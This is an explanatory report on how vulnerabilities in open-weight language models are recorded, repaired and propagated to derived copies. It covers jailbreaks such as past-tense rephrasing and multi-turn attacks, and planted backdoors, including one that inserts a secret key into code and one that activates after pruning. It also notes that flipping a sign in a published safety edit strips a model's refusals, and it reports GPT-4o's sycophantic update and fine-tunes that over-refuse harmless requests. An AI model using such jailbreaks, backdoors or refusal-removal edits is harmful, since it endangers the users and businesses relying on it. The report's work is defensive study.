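A CWE entry describes a category of weakness, so it contains no specific flaw to reproduce and no list of affected models to search. An integrator can use CWE-1427 to check how its own application builds prompts, but not to choose between two models.

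### One record, field by field

Promptfoo's catalogue comes closest of these to what an integrator running an open-weight model would want. Its *Pervasive Multi-turn Jailbreaks* summarises Cisco's 2025 tests of multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models.

| Field | What the record contains | What an integrator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | LMVD-13c741bf, "not an official CVE identifier" | Cite it; a scanner that looks up CVE IDs won't find it |
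| Affected systems | Eight model names as free text | Compare them by eye with the model it runs |
| Examples | Attack strategies, but no actual prompts | Build a similar attack, not repeat this one |
| Attacker's access | Black-box, meaning the attacker only needs to send text | Conclude that any user of its product could try |
| Severity | Not rated | Nothing |
| Verification | Reported in the paper; no documented reproduction | Read the paper |
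| Mitigation | Six general measures, such as filters, rate limits and further training | Apply them, as it could with almost any model |
| File hash, version range, fixed version | No such fields | Nothing |

The free-text names cause problems. Promptfoo gives the Mistral model's full name as "Large-Instruct-2047", but the correct number is 2407. Promptfoo copied the error from the paper by Chang and colleagues, who ran the tests for Cisco and mistyped the number, though their reference list has it right. A program searching that field for the correct name would find no match.

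Promptfoo is also inconsistent about what naming a model means. The record describes the vulnerability as "confirmed" in all eight models, while the API documentation describes listed models as "not confirmed vulnerable products". The documentation is the safer guide. Chang and colleagues caution that repeating their tests may not give identical results.

Promptfoo's machine-readable data is even easier to misread, because it puts the internal identifier in a field named "cveId" and the tested models in one named "affectedModels". For a well-known experiment in which researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models, an older layout of the website listed three Claude products under "Affects". The backdoors were in the experimental models, not in the products that customers used. The website now labels tested models "evaluated", but the data field is still named "affectedModels".

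### One model, three copies

Even if every name were spelled correctly, there would still be the harder problem of deciding what a name should cover. Promptfoo's list of models includes Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It also includes "Llama 3.1 70B Instruct AWQ", a copy quantised by a method called AWQ, and "Llama 3.1 70B Hanami X1", which, judging by its name, is a fine-tuned relative. The three are separate text entries with nothing to link them. Suppose a finder publishes a jailbreak for Meta's original, and three integrators each run one of these models.

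The most exact way to identify a model is by a file hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If the finder's record includes the hashes of Meta's files, the first integrator gets a definite match. The second gets none, because quantising rewrites nearly all the numbers, even though the jailbreak will quite likely still work. The third gets none either, because saving the same numbers in another file format changes the hash. An integrator therefore can't tell from a missing match whether a jailbreak works. Hashes are much better suited to a backdoor in one tampered file, because the integrator then only needs to know whether it has that file.

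Searching by name can instead return too many models. A search for "Llama 3.1 70B" should find all three models, but it also returns the plain model that Meta released alongside the Instruct version, and any derived model whose maker has reduced the weakness through training. An exact search avoids this but misses related models. It may also miss the same model under another spelling. Promptfoo has separate entries for "Llama 2 7B Chat", "Llama2-chat-7B" and "Llama 2-7B-chat-hf", which are apparently one model. Its total of 1,119 evaluated models is therefore a count of names, and the number of distinct models is probably lower.

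The name "Hanami X1" at least includes its ancestor's name. Makers of derived models don't have to do this, and the numbers in a weights file aren't labeled with their origin. Such omissions may partly explain why Hugging Face counts many more models with a Qwen tag than it counts as Qwen derivatives.

### Package URLs and bills of materials

Software has a similar but milder naming problem. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how hard it is to connect a flaw in an upstream component to the products that contain it. Components pass through several parties, people name them inconsistently, and identifiers are often incomplete. This causes false alarms and manual checking, and leaves customers unable to tell whether a flaw affects them.

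Olandt suggested putting package URLs in software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. A package URL gives a component's source, name and version in a standard format. For example, `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.22.0` means version 0.22.0 of vLLM from PyPI, the main site for Python packages. If every component on the list has a package URL, a scanner can compare the list with vulnerability records without relying on approximate name matches.

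The forum was about software, but package URLs also work for models on Hugging Face, where they consist of the account, the repository and the identifier of one exact revision. Using these URLs would end the confusion over 2047 and 2407. It would not connect the three Llama models, which come from different repositories and so have unrelated package URLs. Version ranges are also awkward, because revision identifiers on the hub are strings of letters and digits with no visible order, unlike version numbers such as vLLM 0.21 and 0.22. A record therefore has to list every affected revision, or a scanner has to check the repository's history. An identical copy uploaded to another account also gets a different package URL, although its hash stays the same.

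An AI bill of materials extends the list of components to models and the data behind them. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose one with entries for a model's version, creator, data sources, dependencies and the foundation model it builds on. That last entry could connect the three copies:

| The finder's record identifies Meta's original by | Original | Quantised copy | Fine-tuned copy |
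|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Match | No match | No match |
| Exact name | Match, if the spelling agrees | No match | No match |
| Package URL | Match | No match | No match |
| Package URL, checked against a bill of materials that names parent models | Match | Match through its parent | Match through its parent, if the maker declared it |

A bill of materials would also help the customers of a finished product, who often can't see which model is inside. But an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a merged model has little reason to write one. Software teams can generate much of their bill of materials automatically from the files that tell a computer how to build the program. A merged or fine-tuned model needs no such file to run, so once its maker has lost track of which models it came from, others may be unable to find out.

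A match through a parent model is also weaker evidence of a flaw than an exact match. Quantising can change how a model responds to a given prompt, and fine-tuning can strengthen or remove its refusals. The scanner should report such a model as possibly affected and leave the integrator to test it.

### Proposals for a new database

Fazelnia and colleagues want their bill of materials to support a new AI counterpart to the NVD. Each record would have 15 fields, including an "AI-CVE ID", the model's details, affected products, severity, mitigation, vendor and status, but none for a file hash. The status field would show whether anyone has fixed the flaw, which is an improvement on Promptfoo's record.

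The sample record from Fazelnia and colleagues shows how easily naming goes wrong. It describes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. It lists two separate services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, as the model's name, and Facebook as the model's creator. It gives the affected products as "Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services", which would alert a large share of the world's companies. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a flaw to specific AI products "may require further research", and they also leave open how to score severity.

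Others would rather extend an existing database. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that building on the CVE Program would be the quickest way to get new standards into use, because companies' tools already depend on it. The company points out that the program has historically left out harmful files such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. But the current rules allow a CNA to give a maliciously modified product an ID, so covering tampered weights may take less change than the company suggests. The company also supports a White House plan for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats. Faster sharing would help, but members would still have to work out which of their models each warning was about.

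For jailbreaks, a database could store the test as well as the names of affected models. An integrator with a quantised copy of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 can already take one of AVID's garak reports, run the same test on its own copy and compare the results. This is a more reliable way to tell whether the copy is affected than any identifier, but the result is a success rate rather than a yes or no, so someone has to decide how high a rate is too high. In CWE-1427, MITRE advises running each test several times, because a model's answers vary, and repeating the tests whenever the weights change.

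## How a developer repairs released weights, and how the repair reaches copies

A developer repairing a jailbreak tries to lower the attack's success rate without making the model worse for other users. In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain why this is harder than patching software. A model has no single faulty line to correct, and repairs tend to be partial and have serious drawbacks. Their main example is image classifiers, which faint patterns of noise can fool. The winning entry in a competition to repair this weakness needed extra training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the noise still fooled it more than half the time.

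Lohn and Hoffman give four reasons why a developer may leave a known flaw alone. There may be no complete repair, retraining may cost too much, the repaired model may perform worse, or protection against one attack may make another easier. OpenAI noticed a bug in GPT-3 that it could have removed by correcting the dataset and retraining the model, but it didn't think the fix was worth the estimated $4.6 million.

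The brief is older than ChatGPT, and developers now have cheaper options than retraining a model from scratch. They can train the existing weights a little further, edit a small part of them, or attach a small add-on, and some of these repairs take only hours or minutes. Recent experiments support the other three reasons.

### Reproducing the flaw

One jailbreak rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past. A model that refuses to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail may answer when asked how people used to make them. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repaired this flaw in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their work shows most of the steps a developer would take.

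The researchers first measured the flaw. They reworded each of 100 harmful requests from a standard collection 20 times in the past and present tenses, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The past-tense attack succeeded 28% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. A developer working from an outsider's report would also have to check that the attack works on the weights alone, because the outsider may have only bypassed a product's filter or system prompt.

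The developer next gathers examples. Park and colleagues collected requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and requests that it refused in both tenses. Comparing the two groups helped them find the parts of the network involved in the jailbreak. The training also needs plenty of ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse everything.

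### Changing the weights

The simplest repair is to train the model further on examples of the right behaviour. Park and colleagues tried this with a mixture of 30% refusals of past-tense requests and 70% ordinary chat. They compared it with their own method, ASGuard, which has three steps:

1. Find the attention heads (components that carry information between words in a text) that are active when the jailbreak works but not when it fails.
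2. Learn a set of multipliers that turn the output of those heads up or down until the model refuses.
3. Train the whole model to refuse with the multipliers in place, then take them out, so that only the new weights remain.

The table gives results for both methods, including scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The harmless requests come from a benchmark of difficult cases, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals than the table shows.

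| Model | Version | Past-tense attacks that worked | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| | Further training | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |
| | ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2 |
| | Further training | 0% | 98.5% | 74.1 |
| | ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2 |
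| | Further training | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1 |
| | ASGuard | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Original | 28% | 43.5% | 60.5 |
| | Further training | 8% | 91.8% | 58.4 |
| | ASGuard | 9% | 69.2% | 60.6 |

Park and colleagues rightly call the further-trained Qwen practically unusable, but their own repaired Qwen refuses more than five times as many harmless requests as the original. An integrator with a customer-service product might well prefer the original, even though it can be jailbroken.

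The right amount of training is also hard to guess, because a mixture that is too weak for one model can badly damage another. With 5% refusals in the mixture, the attack still worked on Qwen 47% of the time. The same mixture stopped the attack completely on Gemma, but Gemma's MMLU score fell from 72.2 to 43.1.

The experiments also include a repair that created a new weakness. Further training Llama against a different jailbreak, LogiBreak, cut the attack's success rate from 30% to zero, but the model's score for refusing openly toxic requests fell from 88.5% to 59.3%. A developer who tested only LogiBreak would have missed that drop.

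Repair is harder still when someone has deliberately trained the safety out of a model. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports attempts to restore such versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 by further training. Several training methods were only partly effective against one kind of tampering, and retraining occasionally made the model less safe after two other kinds.

### Patches that stay outside the weights

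In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to fix models with small patches, like those software companies send out between major releases. Their patch is 50 "virtual tokens", which are learned numbers in the form the model uses internally for words. The integrator's software puts these tokens in front of every input. To make a patch, the vendor needs a safer model's answers, but not its weights. The vendor trains the patch first to make the flawed model imitate those answers, and then to make it more likely to give them than its own.

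On Llama-2-7B, a patch of about 200,000 numbers reduced toxic output by 69%. A LoRA adapter, a set of small extra weights attached to the model's layers, reduced it by 73% but was 200 times larger. The adapter slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. Training the patch took 1.7 hours.

Unlike software patches, which can usually be installed one after another, the model patches that Arif and colleagues tested interfered with each other. They made one patch for toxicity and another for gender bias. The toxicity patch alone cut the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two patches returned it to 100%. Freezing the first patch and training the second to sit beside it gave 83%, which doesn't fit well with their conclusion that simply joining patches together works. The best method, retraining a single patch on one problem and then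 the other, still gave 58%. So a developer can't release the patches separately and expect integrators to install both. Each new patch has to replace the last one and go through all the old tests again.

A patch of this kind is a mitigation, because it doesn't change the weights, and an attacker with his own copy can leave it out.

### Removing a backdoor

Backdoors allow more precise repairs, at least when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights directly without any training. They run the model with and without the trigger, record its internal activations, and take the average difference. This gives a direction, *b*, along which the activations move when the backdoor fires. If *b* has length 1, the basic edit to a layer's weights *W* is:

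`W_new = W − b(bᵀW)`

The term in brackets measures how much the layer writes along *b*, and the edit subtracts that part. After the edit, the layer can no longer write in that direction.

The basic edit also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse. In one test on Gemma, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore hold four refusal directions fixed while they remove the backdoor, and correct for drift as they move up through the layers. This reduced the increase to about 6 points.

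They tested the full method on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models and compared it with several alternatives.

| Repair | Backdoor success, Gemma 3 | Backdoor success, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Further training on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Further training with the trigger inserted in harmless prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Further training removed some backdoors almost entirely but had little effect on others, a difference the averages don't show. One backdoor made the model insert a secret key into computer code. After training with the trigger in harmless prompts, that attack still worked at least 84% of the time in every version, whereas NEEDLE reduced it to zero. NEEDLE did worst on a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, where the attack still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen. This makes sense,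 since the method is designed to leave refusals alone.

The defender often doesn't know the trigger. Kim and colleagues leave that problem to separate methods for recovering triggers from a model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. The idea depends on different backdoors using similar mechanisms inside the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests this by putting eight backdoors into models, removing them one at a time and measuring what happens to the others.

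### Testing the repair

A developer who fixes the image library can read the corrected line of code and see that the bug is gone. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so the developer has to test the repaired model by attacking it many times and counting how many attacks succeed.

Suppose the old attack fails in all 300 trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, the attack would still succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts. Someone with their own copy of the model could make 300 attempts in an afternoon and would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer would need about three million failures in a row to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

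A shorter test gives even weaker evidence. If the attack fails in all 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

Even this calculation favors the developer, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. But 300 runs of one prompt are weak evidence about the next prompt. Attackers also adapt to a repair, and 300 failures of the old attack don't limit how often a new one can succeed. Arif and colleagues did test their patch against adaptive attacks, which fully compromised the unpatched models. The patched models resisted these attacks as well as the safer models whose answers they had learned from. How the patch would fare against stronger adaptive attacks is still unknown.

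A fair test therefore needs requests that weren't used to make the repair. Park and colleagues drew their repair examples and their past-tense test from the same collection of 100 harmful requests, so the 8% in the table may make ASGuard look more effective than it is. Their tests with other attacks are more persuasive. Repairing the Llama model only for past-tense questions also cut LogiBreak's success rate from 30% to 15% and that of another attack, GCG, from 15% to 1%. When they traced the repaired model's attention heads again, only one of the heads they had blamed for the jailbreak still showed up, and they list ten that no longer did. This suggests that the training changed how the model handles such requests and didn't just teach it to recognise the test.

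A repair can lower the average success rate of adversarial prompts without changing which prompts work best. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single adjustment to a model's activations changed how often 3,212 adversarial prompts worked. At the strongest setting, the average fell from 48% to 21%. Over a smaller range of settings, the average changed but the ranking of prompts stayed much the same, so an attacker who had kept a list of the most effective prompts could try those first.

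The developer also has to test for lost abilities, and can only test the ones it thinks of. MMLU would reveal the damage to Gemma, but if a repaired model had become worse at, say, summarising police reports for an integrator in Turkey, MMLU wouldn't reveal it and the integrator would have to find out for itself.

Almost all these experiments used small models, most with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion. The results don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to repair.

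### Publishing the repaired version

A developer can upload the repaired weights as a new revision of the existing repository or under a new name. A new revision reaches people whose software always fetches the latest files, including some who didn't want their model to change. Using a new name avoids these unwanted changes, but people who aren't looking for the new release will miss it. Either way, a useful notice would identify the old and new files exactly and say which attacks the developer tried, how many times, how often they worked before and after the repair, and which abilities got worse.

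Lohn and Hoffman would include a working attack in the notice. A security team can tell from the version number whether ordinary software is vulnerable, but models often differ from one user to the next, so the team may have to try the attack on its own copy. They also expected the job of dealing with flaws to shift from vendors towards users, and argued that disclosure should be addressed to users as well. Their forecast was about machine learning in general, but it already holds for open weights, because only users can install the new version.

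Developers can withdraw a model that behaves badly when they control the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The paper contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. It had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written.

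A developer can replace weights on customers' own devices if it controls an update channel. When Apple improved the models behind Face ID in 2019, it could send them out with a phone update. A downloaded weights file doesn't come with such a channel.

Casper and colleagues list pulling and replacing hazardous models among the measures for open weights. They accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its distributor stops offering it, even though existing copies stay in use. A takedown therefore works best before many people have downloaded the files or built on them.

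Hubs don't always remove models that lack safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they link to Hugging Face's search results for "uncensored" and "abliterated", words that makers put in model names as a selling point. So if a developer trains a jailbreak out of its model, anyone who liked the old behaviour can often find it on the same site, in a version that doesn't need a jailbreak.

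### How far a model's family extends

The repaired file replaces only the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps which models on Hugging Face come from which. In its snapshot, the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantised copies. The rest of the family descended from just two of the fine-tunes.

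If IBM repaired Granite, it could start with the publishers of 18 models, two of whom would matter far more than the others. But several outside publishers would still have to pass the repair along before it reached the fifth generation. Some families are much larger, and the records are incomplete. Only 67% of the 1.86 million models had a model card, where a maker would normally pass on a warning. Cards also tend to get shorter and contain more automatically generated text from parent to child.

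Researchers are trying to infer which models were derived from which when that information is missing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which every model except the first has exactly one parent, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. Hugging Face doesn't meet either condition, because merged models have several parents and people can delete models they have uploaded.

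A fine-tuned model often inherits its parent's weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight released models and five ordinary fine-tunes of each, for tasks such as coding and mathematics. They developed attacks using the released model and other fine-tunes of it, then tried them on a fine-tune they had not been able to query. On average, the attacks worked 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the parent. The methods they tried that did not use the parent never worked more than about 40% of the time. An integrator that keeps its fine-tuned weights secret is therefore still exposed if an attacker can guess which model it started from.

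Jailbreaks pass easily from a parent model to its fine-tunes, yet models that developers have trained in the same way can be vulnerable to different ones. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers a likely explanation. It found that transfer depends on how strong the attack is and how similarly the two models represent text internally. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, while two models that started from different random weights may end up further apart, even with identical training. Ancestry is therefore a better guide to whom to warn than a similar training recipe, though testing the actual copy is better than either.

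### Adding the repair to a fine-tuned model

An integrator with a fine-tuned model has two main ways to take over the developer's repair. It can repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired weights, which is the safer choice if it still has the data and the money. Otherwise it can try the weight-difference method:

`W_new = W_finetuned + (W_repaired − W_base)`

The part in brackets is everything the developer changed in the repair. Suppose one weight was 0.50 in the original, 0.56 after the integrator's fine-tuning and 0.47 in the developer's repaired version. The repair lowered it by 0.03, so the new weight is 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53. A program does this for every weight in the file, without training or examples.

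The same sum can be written as `W_repaired + (W_finetuned − W_base)`, which adds the integrator's changes to the repaired model. An integrator that fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter has already stored its changes separately, so it can attach the adapter to the repaired weights and get the same result.

The method needs the fine-tuned weights, the repaired weights and the exact version of the original weights that the integrator started from. All three must have the same architecture, so that each number in one has a counterpart in the others. The repair also has to be a modest change to the same model. If the developer trained a new model from scratch and gave it the next version number, the subtraction will still run, but the result will be meaningless.

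*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) shows how much closeness between model versions matters. The researchers took the changes that turned the plain Llama 3.1 into a model that follows instructions and added them to the plain Llama 3.0. They call this backporting, after the practice of adapting a software update to an older version. The older model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly above that of Llama 3.0's own instruction-following version.

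They then treated five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2, as successive versions. The last snapshot scored 65.5%. Adding changes taken from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, higher than fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Adding changes from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6%. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also warns that simple addition may fail when two base models differ significantly, and tries to line up their internal structures first.

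Those experiments measured mathematical ability, but a repair has to transfer refusals. Several groups have used weight differences for safety. Because safety is much easier to break than to build, the method in *LSSF* (2026) starts by training a model on harmful examples to make an unsafe version. It then subtracts the unsafe weights from the original weights to get a "safety vector", and adds the most important part of that vector to fine-tuned models. *EnchTable* (2025) describes a related method, but reports that plain addition has fundamental limits in stability and generalisation.

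Adding the repair to a fine-tuned model does not guarantee that it will work, because the effects of weight changes do not simply add up. The integrator's fine-tuning may have changed weights that the repair depends on, or changed others in ways that cancel its effect. Two changes that each work alone can interfere with each other, as the averaged patches for toxicity and bias did. The integrator therefore has to repeat the jailbreak tests on the combined model, and then check that it still performs its intended task.

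#### One patch for many fine-tunes

A developer could also make one general patch and let every owner of a fine-tune apply it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested this on public models that strangers had fine-tuned for their own purposes, which is much closer to real conditions than most such work. They compare the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a safety direction, *v*, and then strengthen it:

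`W_new = W + λv(vᵀW)`

This edit is nearly the same as the one that removes a backdoor, but it has a plus sign and a setting, λ, that controls its strength. With a minus sign, the same formula removes a model's refusals, so publishing the direction also helps people who want to remove them. Finding the direction for a small model took one or two minutes on a single graphics card. The owner of a fine-tune can attach the patch when loading the model and remove it later.

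Han and Takahashi scored the models on safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The eight models in their main Llama group had lost an average of 4.9 points out of 100 on safety compared with Meta's instruction-tuned original, though one had lost 14 points and another had gained 6. The patch raised safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than the group had lost. Across all four scores, it recovered about 55% of the loss.

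In the Qwen group, safety hadn't fallen on average. The fine-tunes' main fault was refusing too many harmless requests, and a patch that strengthens refusals is poorly suited to fixing that. It recovered about 36% of the overall loss, with sharper trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Han and Takahashi tested the patch on fixed prompts and don't claim that it resists attackers who adapt to it. The patch also raises a model's general tendency to refuse rather than targeting a particular jailbreak, so it can't replace the developer's repair of a specific flaw.

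### Quantised and merged copies

Somebody has to remake the quantised copies from the repaired file. Quantising rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and a small correction can disappear in the rounding. If the permitted values were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and its repaired value of 0.47 would both become 0.5. Real methods are more sophisticated, but the example shows why an owner can't simply add the difference between the original and repaired weights to a quantised file. It also shows why the new quantised copy needs its own jailbreak tests even when the full-size model has passed.

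Compression can also bring out a flaw that a developer would miss by testing only the full-size model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates this with pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until someone prunes it, after which it answers harmful requests.

The publishers of the 13 quantised copies made directly from IBM's Granite can replace them mostly by running the same program again, but they have to know about the repair and still care enough to do it.

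Merged models are harder to repair. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in two parents. If one parent's developer publishes a repair, adding it to the merged model in the same proportion applies only half of each change, which may be too little to stop the jailbreak. Adding the full change may disrupt what the merge took from the other parent, and the other parent may have the same weakness and no repair. More elaborate merges use different proportions in different layers. If the maker hasn't kept a record of those proportions, the practical choice is to treat the merged model as a new model with its own flaw, and to train, test and publish it separately.

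## What integrators can do in their own systems

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a customer-service agent on an open-weight model that it has fine-tuned on old support conversations. The agent answers 10,000 messages a day, looks up orders and pays refunds. Then somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the original model, and its developer has no patched version. Any visitor can type the jailbreak into the shop's chat window.

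Microsoft and NVIDIA have written a paper for companies that run such models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic reports that it describes 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and human-AI interaction. Its main warning is that companies running bare weights files may have to supply their own filters and monitoring, because safeguards run by the provider are "no longer universally enforceable". The paper also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance. The shop's agent may therefore be easier to jailbreak than its parent model, and ordinary quality checks wouldn't reveal this.

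Microsoft and NVIDIA both profit when businesses run open models. Microsoft (2026) offers NVIDIA's Nemotron models on its Azure cloud, where they run on NVIDIA's chips, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that wider use of open-weight models could raise chip sales. Both companies therefore have an incentive to present the risks as manageable and to leave customers to handle them. That is a reason to check their advice against other evidence, though most of the advice holds up.

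The integrator's options protect against different flaws:

| Option | Bug in loading code | Tampered weights | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Shows which servers to update | Shows where the bad file is | Shows which products to test |
| Check the file's origin | Keeps out strangers' malicious files | Detects changes made after signing | No help |
| Limit tools and data | Contains an intruder, if the limits cover the server too | Limits what the backdoor can do | Limits what the attacker can reach |
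| Filter inputs and outputs | No help against a malicious file, which runs before any prompt arrives | May catch the harmful output | Stops many attacks |
| Monitor | May reveal an intrusion | May reveal strange commands or connections | May reveal repeated attempts |
| Switch model | Rarely necessary | Removes the backdoor, unless the new model shares the altered weights | Stops attacks that don't transfer |
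| Fine-tune a repair | No help | Unreliable if the trigger is unknown | Lowers the success rate |

### Finding every copy

The shop has one copy of the model on one server, but a larger company may have dozens, some renamed and some inside products it bought. An AI bill of materials would list them, but many companies don't have one. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), enterprises rarely record how they alter models after downloading them.

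Cisco's free toolkit can help integrators trace model files of unknown origin. It compares two models' architecture, weights and tokenizers (the components that cut text into pieces) to judge whether they share an origin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists similar methods, along with watermarks that a developer can put in the weights so that even modified copies remain identifiable.

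After a match, the integrator still has to test the model for the flaw. Cisco found that the industry has no consistent definition of when one model derives from another, so reviewers may disagree about what counts as a match. The toolkit also requires the model's files, so if a product hides its model, the integrator has to ask the supplier.

### Checking where the file came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because tests show how a file behaves but not whether it is the file the developer published. The usual check is a cryptographic signature. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format, the publisher's software calculates a hash for each file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes. The integrator recalculates the hashes and verifies the signature. The check fails if even one weight has changed since the signing.

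A valid signature proves that the files are the ones a particular identity signed, but not that the signer is honest, the training data was clean or the model resists jailbreaks. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes integrity claims, which vouch for an exact file, from provenance claims, which vouch for the process that made it. A signature on a weights file alone supports only an integrity claim.

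The publisher's name also doesn't show everything that went into a model. Cisco found in public documentation that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen weights. NVIDIA's signature on such a model would be valid, but an integrator looking for flaws inherited from Qwen would also have to read the documentation.

A signature also covers only the files the publisher signed. A model's directory often includes templates that format the conversation before it reaches the model, and an attacker who alters a template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Signing the whole directory would prevent this, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

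Fine-tuning or quantising a model creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. As *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, whoever makes the change has to hash and sign the new file, and do so again after every later change. An integrator can sign its own fine-tune to detect tampering on its server, but that signature provides no evidence about the parent model.

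Signing a model is also of no use if nobody checks the signature. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes signature checks on the server side as still manual, apart from add-ons such as one that Red Hat distributes. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, but this does not reduce the integrator's exposure.

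Some integrators rely on the hub or cloud provider to scan files instead. Microsoft scans prominent models in its Azure catalogue, but according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, the company tells customers that no scan can detect every malicious action.

### Limiting tools and data

This is the most useful option for the shop. As with the hypothetical bank assistant, ordinary software can restrict lookups to the logged-in customer's records, whatever the model outputs. The shop's programmers can also send refund requests above €50 to a member of staff and cap the total refunded each day. The jailbreak will still work on the model, but the attacker will get only his own order history and perhaps a small refund.

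The same limits help against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model could leak credentials because it had a tool for running commands and a connection to the internet. Without them, the same command would have had no effect. For bugs in loading code, the limits must cover the server as well as the model, because the attacker's code bypasses the agent's permissions. The shop could run the serving software in an account that can't read the customer database and allow outgoing connections only to known addresses. RAND, a US research organisation, also recommends isolating weight storage and regularly scanning for vulnerabilities in the systems that manage the weights.

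NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on identity, permissions, guardrails, logs and evaluation as well as on the weights. Tarre (2026), in *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls*, reports that many security specialists agree. The argument serves NVIDIA's interests, but it is correct about the shop, where a badly designed refund tool would be dangerous with any model.

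Limiting the agent's tools makes it less useful, because every refund that goes to a person is one the agent was supposed to handle. The agent must still be able to pay some refunds on its own, and an attacker may ask for many at €49, so the shop needs the daily cap too. Limits on tools also don't prevent harmful text, since a jailbroken agent needs no tool to give a visitor instructions for making a poison.

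### Filtering inputs and outputs

A guard model is a separate model that classifies messages as harmful or harmless. The integrator can put one in front of the main model to check requests, behind it to check answers, or both.

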